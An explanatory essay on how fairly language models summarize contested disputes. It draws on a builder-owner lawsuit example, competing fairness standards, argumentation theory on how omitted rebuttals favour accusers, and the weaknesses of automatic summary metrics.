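# Can Language Models Fairly Summarize Long, Contested Disputes?

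## What a fair summary of a dispute would have to do

A summary of a dispute condenses a much longer set of documents in which two sides contradict each other. Judges and arbitrators use such summaries when the filings run to hundreds of pages, and newspaper editors and voters use them too, the latter to learn what a ballot measure is about. Clerks, lawyers and journalists once wrote nearly all of them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many. Whether they do so fairly depends partly on how fairness is defined. Legislators, broadcasting regulators, encyclopedia editors and computer scientists have all had to define it for their own purposes, and their definitions differ.

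The record is everything the two parties to a dispute have put forward. A party can be a litigant, a political group or a loose public camp.

A language model takes in text as one long string and continues it, one fragment of a word at a time, based on everything before it. To get a summary, a user gives the model the whole record and an instruction, and the continuation is the summary. The instruction can be very plain. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) studied how models summarize news from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Its basic instruction didn't mention sides and asked only for "a comprehensive summary that combines information from the following documents".

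Many older programs worked by extraction, which means they picked whole sentences out of the source and put them next to each other. Language models usually compose new sentences, an approach called abstractive summarization, as Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fairness for Whom?* Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* that an abstractive summary contains words that appear nowhere in the source. This makes it hard to trace a sentence back to the passage behind it. That matters in a dispute because a composed sentence may blend the words of both parties, whereas readers can look up who wrote an extracted one.

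### Sources that answer each other

Little of what works for summarizing several news reports of one event works for a two-sided dispute. News reports may lean different ways, but they describe the same event, so a summary can largely merge them, and a detail that appears in five reports out of six is probably important. The documents in a dispute contradict each other, so no single merged account exists. The parties write to persuade and choose the order, adjectives and length accordingly, and a point repeated five times may only mean that a party is insistent. Later documents also answer earlier ones, often paragraph by paragraph, so half of the text makes little sense without the other half.

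Collections of political opinion lack that last feature, though researchers often use them to study disagreement. In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2024) combined about ten short opinion passages into one input, alternating between left-leaning and right-leaning, and had models state each side's view. In their example, about a Hollywood strike, a left-leaning passage discusses the threat from artificial intelligence and a right-leaning one criticizes the industry's casting. Neither passage responds to the other, whereas a defendant in a lawsuit has to respond to the plaintiff's claims.

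### The builder and the owner

Suppose a builder puts an extension on a house and sues the owner for unpaid work. His statement makes ten claims in 2,000 words, about 200 words each. The owner answers all ten in 6,000 words, about 600 words each.

Three of the ten exchanges go as follows. The builder says he finished the extension in May, so the last instalment of $30,000 is due. The owner says it is unfinished because two windows and part of the roof are missing. He says she asked him on site to dig deeper foundations and now refuses to pay the extra $12,000. She produces an email from that same week in which he calls the deeper digging a correction of his own measuring mistake. Finally, he says she kept him from coming back to fix some small defects by changing the locks on 14 June. She admits changing them but says his crew had already stayed away for three weeks and rain was coming in,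 so the new locks do not show that she shut out a willing builder.

A claim is a statement that a party makes against the other side or in its own favour. A rebuttal is a party's answer to a particular claim. The owner answers the claim about the instalment by denying it, and the claim about the foundations by offering contrary evidence. She accepts the fact about the locks but disputes what he infers from it.

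A summary of this dispute can go wrong in its attribution, omissions, or framing. Attribution means saying who made a statement. If a summary shortens "the builder says the owner ordered deeper foundations" to "the owner ordered deeper foundations", it presents an allegation as a fact. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes the usual methods of grading summaries as often insufficient for checking attribution in political debates. An omission would be reporting the claim about the foundations but leaving out the email. Framing is the choice of what to stress and in which words. "The owner locked the builder out" and "the owner secured the abandoned site" describe the same change of locks but steer readers towards opposite verdicts.

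Research on automatic summaries uses two further terms, faithfulness and coverage. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and its coverage is the share of the source's important points that it keeps. A summary can score high on one and low on the other. Deas and McKeown compared ten models with a baseline that copied a single sentence from the source. The copied sentence scored about 97 out of 100 on one measure of faithfulness, while no model reached 55. But it scored lower than every model on coverage.

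Faithfulness also guarantees less in a summary of a dispute than in a summary of a weather report. The record contains both the builder's claim that the owner ordered the digging and her denial, so a summary that repeats only his version, with proper attribution, is still faithful. The omission shows up when coverage is measured separately for each party. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) shows how people can do this by hand. Its raters get a list of the distinct opinions in a product's positive and negative reviews, check which of them a summary mentions, and calculate the share for each group. If a summary of the building dispute keeps all ten of the builder's claims and four of the owner's ten answers, coverage is 100% for him and 40% for her.

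Whether that difference is unfair depends on the standard one applies. At least four are in use.

### Equal space for each side

A long-standing approach is to give both sides equal space, and some legislators have written this into law. In the pamphlet that voters receive before an election, Washington State law limits the argument on each side of a measure to 250 words and the rebuttal to 75. The two committees exchange arguments before writing their rebuttals, which may not raise new points.

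Journalists call a looser form of the rule "balance". Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, quote a definition under which reporters should give the conflicting sides in any significant dispute "roughly equal attention". In *AutoJourn* (2026), an AI system that writes news articles, the instruction for merging summaries of the cases for and against a proposition also emphasizes equal representation. Zhang and colleagues define a precise version called Equal Fairness, under which each of *r* groups should account for 1/*r* of the summary, whatever its share of the source.

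In a 400-word summary of the building dispute, then, the builder and the owner get 200 words each. The owner will object that this cuts her 6,000 words to a thirtieth of their length and the builder's 2,000 only to a tenth. Boykoff and Boykoff note a related problem in a footnote. New and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so equal time favours people whose views are easy to digest. The Washington pamphlet partly avoids the difficulty because each committee knows its limit in advance and does its own cutting. The owner wrote without a limit, and somebody else, or a model, now decides what to cut.

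### Space in proportion to what each side filed

Computer scientists who study summaries have more often started from proportion. Under what Zhang and colleagues call Ratio Fairness, each group's share of the summary should match its share of the source. They use this definition in their experiments because they think a summary should compress a text while following its original distribution. Shandilya and colleagues call the same idea proportional representation. The builder wrote a quarter of the record and the owner wrote the rest, so a 400-word summary would give him 100 words and her 300.

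Much of this research began with tweets and customer reviews, where it makes sense to give each opinion space in proportion to how many people hold it. If two thirds of the reviewers like a chair, readers should learn that most people like it. But in a lawsuit between two people, a longer filing doesn't represent more people. The owner's reply is long because she had more to explain, or because her lawyer is wordy. A party who knew that a summarizer allotted space by length would also have good reason to file more.

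Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that the rule can fail even for reviews. They imagine a set in which 67% of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the negative 33% are spread evenly over four others. A summary that follows these proportions has to repeat itself on the positive side. They propose asking instead whether each group's documents have an equal chance of being covered by a sentence of the summary, so that one sentence can represent many reviews that make the same point. In a small test of 25 summaries on which the two measures disagreed, human raters agreed more with the coverage measure on 17. Each summary covered only eight short product reviews, which are very different from a court file. Still, counting points rather than words suits the building dispute, because one party wrote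 three times as much as the other but the dispute consists of ten claims and ten answers.

### Weight according to the evidence

Neither equality nor proportion depends on who is right. The best-known complaint about this, that it creates false balance, comes from the reporting of climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff sampled 636 news stories that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans contribute to global warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to that view and to the view that natural fluctuations alone explain the rise in temperature. Another 35% reported both views but stressed the human contribution, the treatment closest to the scientific consensus of the time. By following a norm of fairness, the reporters had made a small group of sceptics look like half of a scientific debate.

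Wikipedia's editors have built the objection into their rules. Their neutrality policy requires them to represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Each view should get space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, which the editors call due weight. The view of a tiny minority should generally get no space, except perhaps in an article about that view. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, disapproves of the present wording. He contrasts it with his own draft of January 2002, which said that an article should represent all sides fairly and should not even insinuate that one of them is correct.

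British broadcasters work under a similar qualification. Ofcom's *Broadcasting Code* (2019) requires "due impartiality" but says they need not divide time equally or air every argument. What counts as due depends on the subject, the type of programme and what the audience is likely to expect, so strength of evidence is at most one consideration among several.

A summarizer who weighed the evidence on the builder's claim about the foundations would put the email near the top and give the builder's version one line. That looks sensible, but it requires someone to judge the evidence. Boykoff and Boykoff could compare newspapers with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and Wikipedia's editors can rely on published literature. No literature exists on whether this extension was finished in May. When reliable sources conflict and are about equally prominent, Wikipedia's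 rule is to describe both views and work for balance, which is close to equal treatment. A summarizer who goes further and decides that the builder's case on the roof is weak has started to do the judge's job.

Some designers of AI systems try for a middle course. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) covers systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, which may mostly favour one side. Under its instruction, the model should not accept a conclusion merely because the document supporting it is longer or more strongly worded. It should weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally, and its answer should reflect the disagreement where a question is genuinely contested. This rules out favouring the owner because she wrote 6,000 words, but the model still has to decide which questions are genuinely contested.

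### Acceptance by both parties

The people a summary describes can also judge whether it is fair. In *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a rule from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport: before criticizing a position, restate it so clearly that the person who holds it thanks you and wishes they had put it that way. Dennett acknowledges that this is not always possible and treats it as a goal. The economist Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test", as Econlib (2011) presents it, similarly requires someone to state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its proponents would. Both rules are for debaters, but they can easily be adapted for summarizers: each party should be able to read the account of its own case and agree that it is correct. Some arbitrations that use AI summaries give the parties a similar chance to check how their case is described.

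A party may agree that a summary includes all her points but not that it states her case correctly. Deas and McKeown ask whether the summary correctly identifies the party's attitude and what that attitude is about, whether it keeps the strength of feeling instead of weakening "praises" to "supports", and whether the reasons it gives come from the source. The owner could accept every word about the locks and still object that the summary describes her as complaining about a late crew when she was accusing the builder of walking off the job.

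A 400-word draft might give each party 200 words. The builder's half states his ten claims in his own terms. The owner's half properly sets out six of her answers, including the email, but omits the other four. The draft meets the standard of equal space but not that of proportion. It represents the evidence on the foundations well. The builder would sign his half, but the owner would refuse to sign hers until it included the four missing answers.

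If the summarizer restores the owner's omitted points, giving the owner 300 words and the builder 100, the proportions match the record and the owner is satisfied. But the builder now has only ten words for each claim, and he may well object that the summary no longer presents his case. If the summarizer instead lets both halves grow until each party is satisfied, the builder's half will say that the owner ordered the deeper foundations, as confidently as his original statement did. It will leave out the email, because he has no reason to want it there, and a reader won't learn of it until the owner's half. Both parties would accept this summary, but someone who wanted claims weighted by their evidence would not. All of these drafts could be entirely faithful to the record.

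How well a model does on real summaries also depends on the measure. Huang and colleagues scored summaries from 13 models separately on equal representation, proportional representation and three other properties, and concluded that no single measure is adequate. The Llama 3 models did best on proportional representation, for example, while the Gemma 3 models were better at keeping the names of the people and organizations involved. Readers' standards of fairness can also change with the topic. Shandilya and colleagues showed six people summaries of tweets about the 2016 American election and the MeToo movement, some of them deliberately lopsided. The six could tell fair summaries from unfair ones, but depending on the topic, they judged by how well a summary represented either the groups who had written the tweets or the opinions in them.

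## How shortening can favour the accuser: the argument from theory

The builder's claim about the foundations fits into one sentence of 15 words: "The builder says the owner ordered deeper foundations and owes him $12,000 for the work." A reader who knows nothing else about the dispute can follow it. A full version of the owner's answer takes 45 words: "The owner denies ordering them. She produces an email that the builder sent in the same week, in which he describes the deeper digging as the correction of a measuring mistake he made himself, so in her view the extra cost is his to bear." Without the builder's sentence before it, a reader wouldn't know what "them" refers to or why the email matters.

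A summarizer can therefore keep a claim without its answer, but hardly the reverse. The owner's answer also takes up more room, because the builder only has to say what happened, while she has to say what happened instead and why anyone should believe her. Answers are not always longer than claims. An accusation of accounting fraud may take pages to explain, and "I was in hospital that day" answers a detailed accusation of burglary in six words. But when the answer is longer, a word limit disadvantages the accused more than the accuser.

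### Ten claims in 200 words

Suppose each of the ten claims takes 15 words and each rebuttal takes 45, the same one-to-three ratio as the two filings. All ten exchanges then need 600 words. A summary limited to 200 words must leave some of this out, and what it omits depends on the rule the summarizer follows.

One natural rule is to name every claim first, since a judge has to know what the case is about. That takes 150 words. The remaining 50 have room for only one rebuttal, so nine claims go unanswered. Under this rule, a party also gains by splitting his complaints into smaller ones. If the builder made thirteen claims, naming them would take 195 words and leave no room for any answer.

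Under the standard of equal space, each party gets 100 words. That fits six of the builder's claims but only two of the owner's rebuttals, so four claims go unanswered. If the summarizer instead divides the space in proportion to the filings, the builder gets 50 words and the owner 150, which is enough for three claims and three rebuttals. Every claim in the summary is then answered, but seven exchanges are left out. The builder can fairly complain that most of his case is missing, and the summary's fairness depends heavily on who chose the three exchanges.

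A summary of *W* words that names *n* claims and answers *m* of them must satisfy 15*n* + 45*m* ≤ *W*, with *m* no larger than *n*. It leaves *n* − *m* claims unanswered. A person or a model with no preference between the parties would still leave nine claims unanswered by following the first rule.

### What one missing answer can change

A theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung can be used to work out which missing answers change the result. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, ignores what arguments are about and how strong they are, and keeps only a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. One argument attacks another if it gives a reason against accepting it. A set of arguments defends an argument A if every argument that attacks A is attacked by some member of the set.

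Dung defines several sets of arguments that a reasonable person might accept. The most cautious is the grounded extension. For a finite dispute, one can build it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adding every argument that the set defends until there are no more to add. Formally, if F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, the grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S.

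The exchange about the locks can serve as an example, with one invented addition. The builder claims that the owner kept him from fixing the defects by changing the locks (A). She answers that his crew had already stayed away for three weeks (B). Suppose he then files a reply saying that she had asked the crew to stay away while she was abroad (C). B attacks A, and C attacks B.

In the full exchange, nothing attacks C, so C enters the grounded extension in the first round. C attacks B, the only attacker of A, so A enters in the second. The grounded extension is therefore {A, C}, and the builder wins the point. If a summary leaves out C, nothing attacks B, so B is accepted, A is rejected, and the owner wins. If the summary also leaves out B, A is accepted because nothing attacks it.

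Each further omission reverses the verdict on A. Dropping C helps the accused, and then dropping B helps the accuser. In the building dispute as the parties filed it, the owner's answer comes last and there is no C, so leaving out B makes a failed claim stand. A tight word limit encourages that omission. The result also holds under Dung's bolder definitions, because he proves that they pick out the same set as his most cautious one when the attacks never run in a circle or go on for ever.

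C is also easy to overlook because it does not mention the locks. A summarizer who ranked passages by their similarity to the main accusation might well drop it for that reason. Dung calls C's role indirect defence, meaning that an argument can determine whether another is accepted without addressing it directly.

### Answers that attack the inference

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two kinds of attack on an argument. A rebutting attack gives a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting attack breaks the step from the reasons to the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. In his example, someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all of them are, which is a rebutting attack. Then Simon, a reliable acquaintance, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts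 the reason for believing Herbert but gives no reason to think he is wrong, since an incompetent ornithologist may still be right by accident.

Pollock's "rebutting" is narrower than the everyday word "rebuttal", which covers any answer to a claim. The owner's email about the foundations is part of a rebutting attack, because it is a reason to think she never ordered the digging. Her answer about the locks is undercutting, because it disputes only the builder's inference.

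How much an omission changes depends on whether the dropped attack was rebutting or undercutting. Pollock notes that rebutting attacks are mutual, so if her denial is a reason against his claim, his claim is also a reason against her denial. In Dung's theory, two arguments that attack each other, with nothing else to decide between them, leave the grounded extension empty. Pollock likewise concludes that if one reliable person reports that it is raining and another reports that it is not, the listener should believe neither. So when a summary drops a rebutting attack, it moves a claim from undecided to accepted. An undercutting attack runs only one way, so dropping it makes a bigger change, moving the claim from defeated to accepted.

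This comparison assumes that all arguments are equally strong. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, explain that in Pollock's later systems an attack succeeds only if it is at least as strong as its target. If a judge trusts the email more than the builder's word, the owner's denial wins outright, and leaving it out of the summary harms her as much as leaving out an undercutting answer would.

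Undercutting answers are also harder to shorten. To preserve the one about the locks, a summary has to state the fact the owner accepts, the inference the builder draws from it and the circumstance that undercuts that inference. A summary that keeps only her opposition might say "The owner denies changing the locks", which is false. If it keeps only the fact, it says "The owner admits changing the locks", which is true and properly attributed but reads like a confession. This second version is more worrying because it would pass a faithfulness check.

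Indirect evidence suggests that summaries lose reasoning more easily than conclusions. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, had eight openly downloadable models summarize 1,049 Canadian court decisions averaging about 4,400 words, and checked whether the summaries kept the legal issues, the judges' reasons and their conclusions. In the 100 decisions they examined most closely, conclusions survived best, even among passages of similar length. Across the full set, the summaries omitted between 28% and 47% of the facts in the important passages and misstated only 3% to 6%. All eight models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and a judge's decision is a single voice rather than an exchange between parties. Still, an undercutting answer consists almost entirely of reasoning, so if models tend to keep conclusions instead, their summaries may omit most of it.

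Researchers have sometimes left out undercutting too. Prakken and Horty recount that a computer model of knowledge included something like it in 1979, but the designers of the formal versions dropped it because they wanted a simpler theory. More recently, *AKReF* (2025), a proposal for turning written arguments into graphs, reports that existing collections of annotated arguments gave no way to identify undercutting attacks. Anyone training a program to check summaries for these attacks would have had little data to use.

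### Readers and degrees of belief

Dung's theory puts arguments either in or out, but people believe things to a degree. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested the three-argument chain on volunteers in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. In one example, argument A is that Alex's car will halt because its battery is not working. B is that the battery works because it was changed today. C is that nobody changed the battery because the garage was closed today. The volunteers' confidence in A's conclusion fell after B and rose again after C, as the theory requires, but did not return to its starting level.

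In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen found the same pattern among 103 people. On a seven-point scale, participants rated A's conclusion 5.61 on average after seeing only A, and 5.21 after also seeing B and C. A separate group that saw all three arguments at once, as a reader of a summary would, gave ratings similar to the lower figure. So the builder may gain a little from a summary that omits the exchange about the locks, even if he won it. The difference is only 0.4 of a point, on toy examples, and the researchers caution that a first objection may prompt people to think of others.

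Some later theories give each argument a strength between 0 and 1, and they produce a similar pattern. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which a proposal starts at 0.5 and each argument from a speaker at 0.2. Supporting arguments then raise their target's strength, and attacking arguments lower it. A single attacker of strength *v* multiplies its target's strength by 1 − *v*. If the builder's claim, A, starts at 0.5, the full chain gives B a strength of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and A a strength of 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. Without C, A has a strength of 0.40. A is strongest, at 0.50, when both B and C are left out.

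Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to European Parliament debates summarized by Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. In these debates, a proposal takes the place of the accusation, and its opponents have to answer it. In the transcript of one debate, support and opposition were nearly even for seven provisions, which had strengths between 0.47 and 0.60. The same provisions had strengths between 0.82 and 1.00 in Haiku's summary and between 0.52 and 0.90 in Sonnet's. On a provision about better regulation, Haiku's summary contained three supporting arguments and one attack, while Sonnet's contained five supporting arguments and six attacks.

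One would expect this pattern if answers get lost, but the evidence is thin. The comparison covers only two debates and relies on Claude Haiku to identify which arguments attacked or supported which. In a separate test, Haiku got only 68% of such pairs right, though human annotators agreed with each other on just 77%, so the task is partly a matter of judgment. The researchers also tried an all-or-nothing test close to Dung's original theory. It detected no change, because none of the provisions was acceptable in either the transcripts or the summaries. When many arguments attack a claim, losing one may not change the result. The three-argument chain fits a lawsuit better, because a claim there often has exactly one answer.

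### Short denials, last words and longer summaries

An answer can be much shorter than the 45 words assumed in the arithmetic. "The owner denies this" is four words. Ten claims and ten such denials come to 190 words, which fits the limit and leaves no claim unanswered.

It is less clear how much a bare denial achieves, because research on correcting false beliefs gives mixed results. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment on popular misconceptions about the brain. The sentence "This statement is false" worked as well as the same sentence with an explanation of about 56 words, and the effect still held a month later. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections work best when they give a detailed reason. In both cases the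 correction typically comes from someone with no stake in the matter. But a judge expects the owner to deny owing $12,000, and so learns very little from her denial. In Dung's terms, the denial produces a draw on the foundations, whereas the email might have won her the point.

She could also answer briefly. "She denies it and cites an email in which he blames his own measuring mistake" has 15 words, the same as the claim. At that length, six complete exchanges fit into 200 words and all ten into 300. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites experiments in which refutations of at most 140 characters (about 25 words) reduced the influence of false claims more than simple retractions did. One answer can sometimes deal with several claims. If the contract required written orders for extra work, one sentence about that clause would answer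 every demand for extra payment.

This objection is serious, and it means that the 45 words are partly a choice, but it has two limits. First, the short version omits that the builder wrote the email in the same week, which is much of what makes the email convincing. Second, the builder's claims can also be shortened. "He claims $12,000 for deeper foundations" has six words, which restores most of the original ratio. A summarizer who condensed only the answers could remove the accuser's advantage, but an instruction to be brief does not require that.

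Speaking last may also help the owner, though the builder would have the last word if he filed a reply. Dung summarizes human argument with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and gives the example of two people whose countries are at war. One says the other's government is blocking negotiations by refusing to recognize his. The other replies that the refusal is mutual, and neither has won. Then the first calls the other's government terrorist, which would justify his own side's refusal, and if nobody answers, he wins. But the last word helps only if the summary includes it. A summarizer who pays most attention to the end of the record would favour the owner, while one who settled on the main points after the first filing would favour the builder.

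The simplest remedy would seem to be a longer summary. With claims of 15 words and rebuttals of 45, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | 200 words | 300 words | 400 words | 600 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name every claim first | 10 claims, 1 rebuttal | 10 claims, 3 rebuttals | 10 claims, 5 rebuttals | 10 claims, 10 rebuttals |
| Equal words per party | 6 claims, 2 rebuttals | 10 claims, 3 rebuttals | 10 claims, 4 rebuttals | 10 claims, 6 rebuttals |
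| Words in proportion to the filings | 3 claims, 3 rebuttals | 5 claims, 5 rebuttals | 6 claims, 6 rebuttals | 10 claims, 10 rebuttals |

At 600 words the problem disappears under two of the rules, but under equal space it first gets worse. Going from 200 to 300 words raises the number of unanswered claims from four to seven, because the extra 50 words on each side make room for four more of the builder's claims but only one more of the owner's answers. She needs 450 words for all ten rebuttals, so the whole summary would have to be 900 words long, and the builder would get 300 more words than he needs to state his claims. The 400-word draft discussed earlier included six of her answers and did better than the table only because it used about 33 words for each.

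A summarizer can also divide its word limit by exchange instead of by party, and set each answer next to its claim, as lawyers do in some schedules. Putting an accusation beside its answer need not strengthen the accusation. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* found no harm in repeating a false claim within the correction. But a 200-word limit would still leave room for only three full exchanges.

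### What each mechanism predicts

If the accused is at a disadvantage because answers take more words than accusations, the accuser's advantage should generally grow as the word limit tightens. It should disappear when claims and answers are equally long, and reverse when an experimenter gives the accuser the long arguments and the accused the short ones. An advantage that remained under all these conditions would need another explanation.

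One possible explanation is that an answer makes little sense without the claim it responds to. If so, summaries should contain many claims without answers but almost no answers without claims, even when both take the same number of words. Totals for each party don't reveal this pattern, because a summary with three claims and the answers to three other claims has the same totals as one with three claims and their own answers. It is more useful to measure the share of claims in the summary that appear with their answers.

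If this argument is right, summaries will keep undercutting answers less often than denials or contrary evidence of equal length. When traces of an undercutting answer remain, they will tend to appear as an admission, or as a denial of something the party never denied.

Swapping the order of the filings tests whether an advantage comes from position. If the owner's statement comes before the builder's, a summarizer who favours openings should favour her. If the builder still does better, the order of the documents is not the cause.

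A summarizer with a strong habit of mentioning both sides might show none of these patterns in a simple count, because every claim would come with a denial. But the summary would include most of the owner's answers while leaving out the reasons behind them, such as the email and the three weeks of absence. Readers would then probably believe the builder more than if they had read her answers in full.

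## What automatic scores detect and what they miss

To check whether a summary left out the owner's email, a person has to read the record first. Doing that for thousands of summaries is expensive, so most researchers use a program to compute a score and ask people to check only a small sample. Any weakness in the score then affects their results. If the score barely changes when the email is left out, the experiment will show little bias, however many such emails the models drop.

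### Shared words and similar meanings

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, compares the words in a summary with those in a reference text, usually a summary written by a person. It splits the reference into overlapping runs of *n* words and calculates what share of them also occur in the summary being scored. When the runs are pairs of words, the score is called ROUGE-2.

Suppose the reference contains "The owner ordered the deeper foundations", which has five pairs of neighbouring words. "The owner never ordered the deeper foundations" repeats four of those pairs, so it scores 0.80, although it means the opposite. "She asked for the digging to go further down" means roughly the same as the reference and scores 0.

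The reference itself may also be poor. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 notes from two collections, which clinicians had written as references for recorded consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its own transcript, and the average per note was about 11 in one collection and 7 in the other. If a reference summary omitted the owner's email, a model's summary would get a higher ROUGE score by omitting it too.

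BERTScore compares meanings, and researchers often use it without a reference, directly against the source. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program then looks up the best match for every word, in both directions:

precision = average, over the words of the summary, of the highest similarity to any word of the source

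recall = average, over the words of the source, of the highest similarity to any word of the summary

High precision means that the summary adds little that isn't in the source, and high recall means that most of the source has a counterpart in the summary. A single score usually combines the two. Recall may barely fall when a summary omits one side's case, because the parties to a dispute write about the same things. Both filings repeatedly mention foundations, locks, windows and dates, so most words in the owner's answer will closely match words in a summary that contains only the builder's version.

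*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* tests both scores on a toy debate. John strongly supports spending more money on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. The last column shows the researchers' own remedy.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
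| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both standard scores rank the paraphrase last. Anyone choosing by BERTScore would pick a summary that reverses two speakers' positions over one that reports all three correctly in new words. BERTScore can also miss differences in balance between summaries of real debates. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a pro-con ratio, the share of arguments about a proposal that favour it. In one debate, the ratio averaged 0.50 in the transcript, 0.52 in Claude Sonnet's summary and 0.65 in Claude Haiku's, yet both summaries had a BERTScore of 0.84.

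### Scoring each speaker separately

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* addresses this problem by trying to reconstruct each speech from the summary. A second model receives the finished summary and one speaker's name, and reconstructs that speaker's issue, position, arguments and proposals from the summary alone. BERTScore then compares the reconstruction with the original speech, and the final score is the average over all speeches. If the summary swaps John's and Paul's views, both reconstructions are wrong. If it states John's view without naming him, the second model has no basis for attributing the view to him, so missing attribution also lowers the score.

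The researchers also use BERTScore's recall and precision separately. Low recall for a group of speakers indicates inclusion bias, meaning that summaries systematically omit what the group said. Low precision indicates hallucination bias, meaning that summaries systematically invent or misstate what the group said. The distinction comes from *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2024), which studied how summarizers treat men and women.

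Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. The choice of reconstruction model made only a moderate difference. When four models reconstructed the same 147 speeches, the scores of any two correlated at 0.74 or more.

That check covers the reconstruction but not the later comparison, which still depends on BERTScore. In the toy debate, the new score does rate the paraphrase above both bad summaries, but only slightly (0.56 against 0.51 and 0.50). The faithful summary, which stays close to the speakers' own words, gets 0.77. A low score may therefore mean that the summary left out a speaker or only that the model used different words. This ambiguity matters less when researchers compare speakers within summaries by the same model, because the rewording affects every speaker.

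In the building dispute, the method would give the owner one score for 6,000 words on ten subjects, so leaving the email out of the summary would hardly change it. Reconstructing each party's position on each of the ten exchanges would be more sensitive, but nobody has validated that version of the method.

### Support for each sentence

Entailment models address faithfulness more directly. Developers train them on pairs of sentences to estimate whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, turned such a model into a score for whole summaries. They pair every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary, and the model estimates the probability *E*ᵢⱼ that source sentence *i* supports summary sentence *j*. For a summary of *N* sentences, the simplest version of the score is

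score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

The score is the average of the highest support found anywhere in the source for each summary sentence. In the researchers' example, a summary's three sentences have support of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score is 0.67. The third sentence is an error, and its low value exposes it. When the researchers gave the model the whole document and the whole summary at once, it put the probability of support at 0.91 and missed the error. A trained variant of the score reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of human-labelled summaries, where guessing would give 50%.

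Deleting the third sentence raises the score from 0.67 to 0.985. That is reasonable for a measure of faithfulness, but the sum includes only the sentences in the summary. A summary that includes all ten of the builder's claims, with attribution, and none of the owner's answers can therefore score close to 1. Adding her answers cannot raise the score much, and may lower it if the model has trouble matching one of them to its source.

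The second blind spot appears only when the source contradicts itself, as the record of a dispute always does. Suppose the model estimates that the summary sentence "The owner ordered deeper foundations" has support of 0.98 from the builder's statement, 0.01 from the owner's denial and 0.02 from the email. The score is the maximum, 0.98, so an unattributed allegation passes as fully supported because the accuser made it. The model also estimates the probability of contradiction, which is presumably high between this sentence and the denial, but the basic score doesn't use it. The builder's filing states the claim directly, without "the builder says that", so a checker that reads one sentence at a time may even give a properly attributed version a lower score.

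Long records cause another problem because many checkers can process only short texts. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) uses a common workaround. For each summary sentence, a program retrieves the most similar source passages, and the checker scores the sentence against each passage and keeps the highest score. In a dispute, the retrieved passages could easily include both the allegation and the denial, and the highest score would again come from the allegation.

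One study tested six checkers on summaries of science fiction stories, computer science papers and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways that should leave its accuracy unchanged, so a good checker should have given the same score before and after. None was fully stable. AlignScore, which was trained on question answering and summarization as well as entailment, gave much lower scores on the court judgments when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened a summary or reworded its statements as equivalent negations. MiniCheck was the most stable but also had trouble with negations, especially in the legal texts. This is a serious weakness for checking summaries of disputes, because many rebuttals are negations. The checkers were also less reliable on sentences that resembled many parts of the source, as central allegations often do in a dispute because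 they recur throughout both filings.

Running the comparison in the other direction, from source to summary, removes the first blind spot. Elaraby and Litman do this in their study of Canadian court decisions. They start from the important passages in the source and measure how well the summary supports each one. A language model splits each passage into single facts, and another labels each fact as supported by the summary, missing from it or contradicted by it. A passage's score is the share of its facts that are supported, and the summary's score is the average over all these passages.

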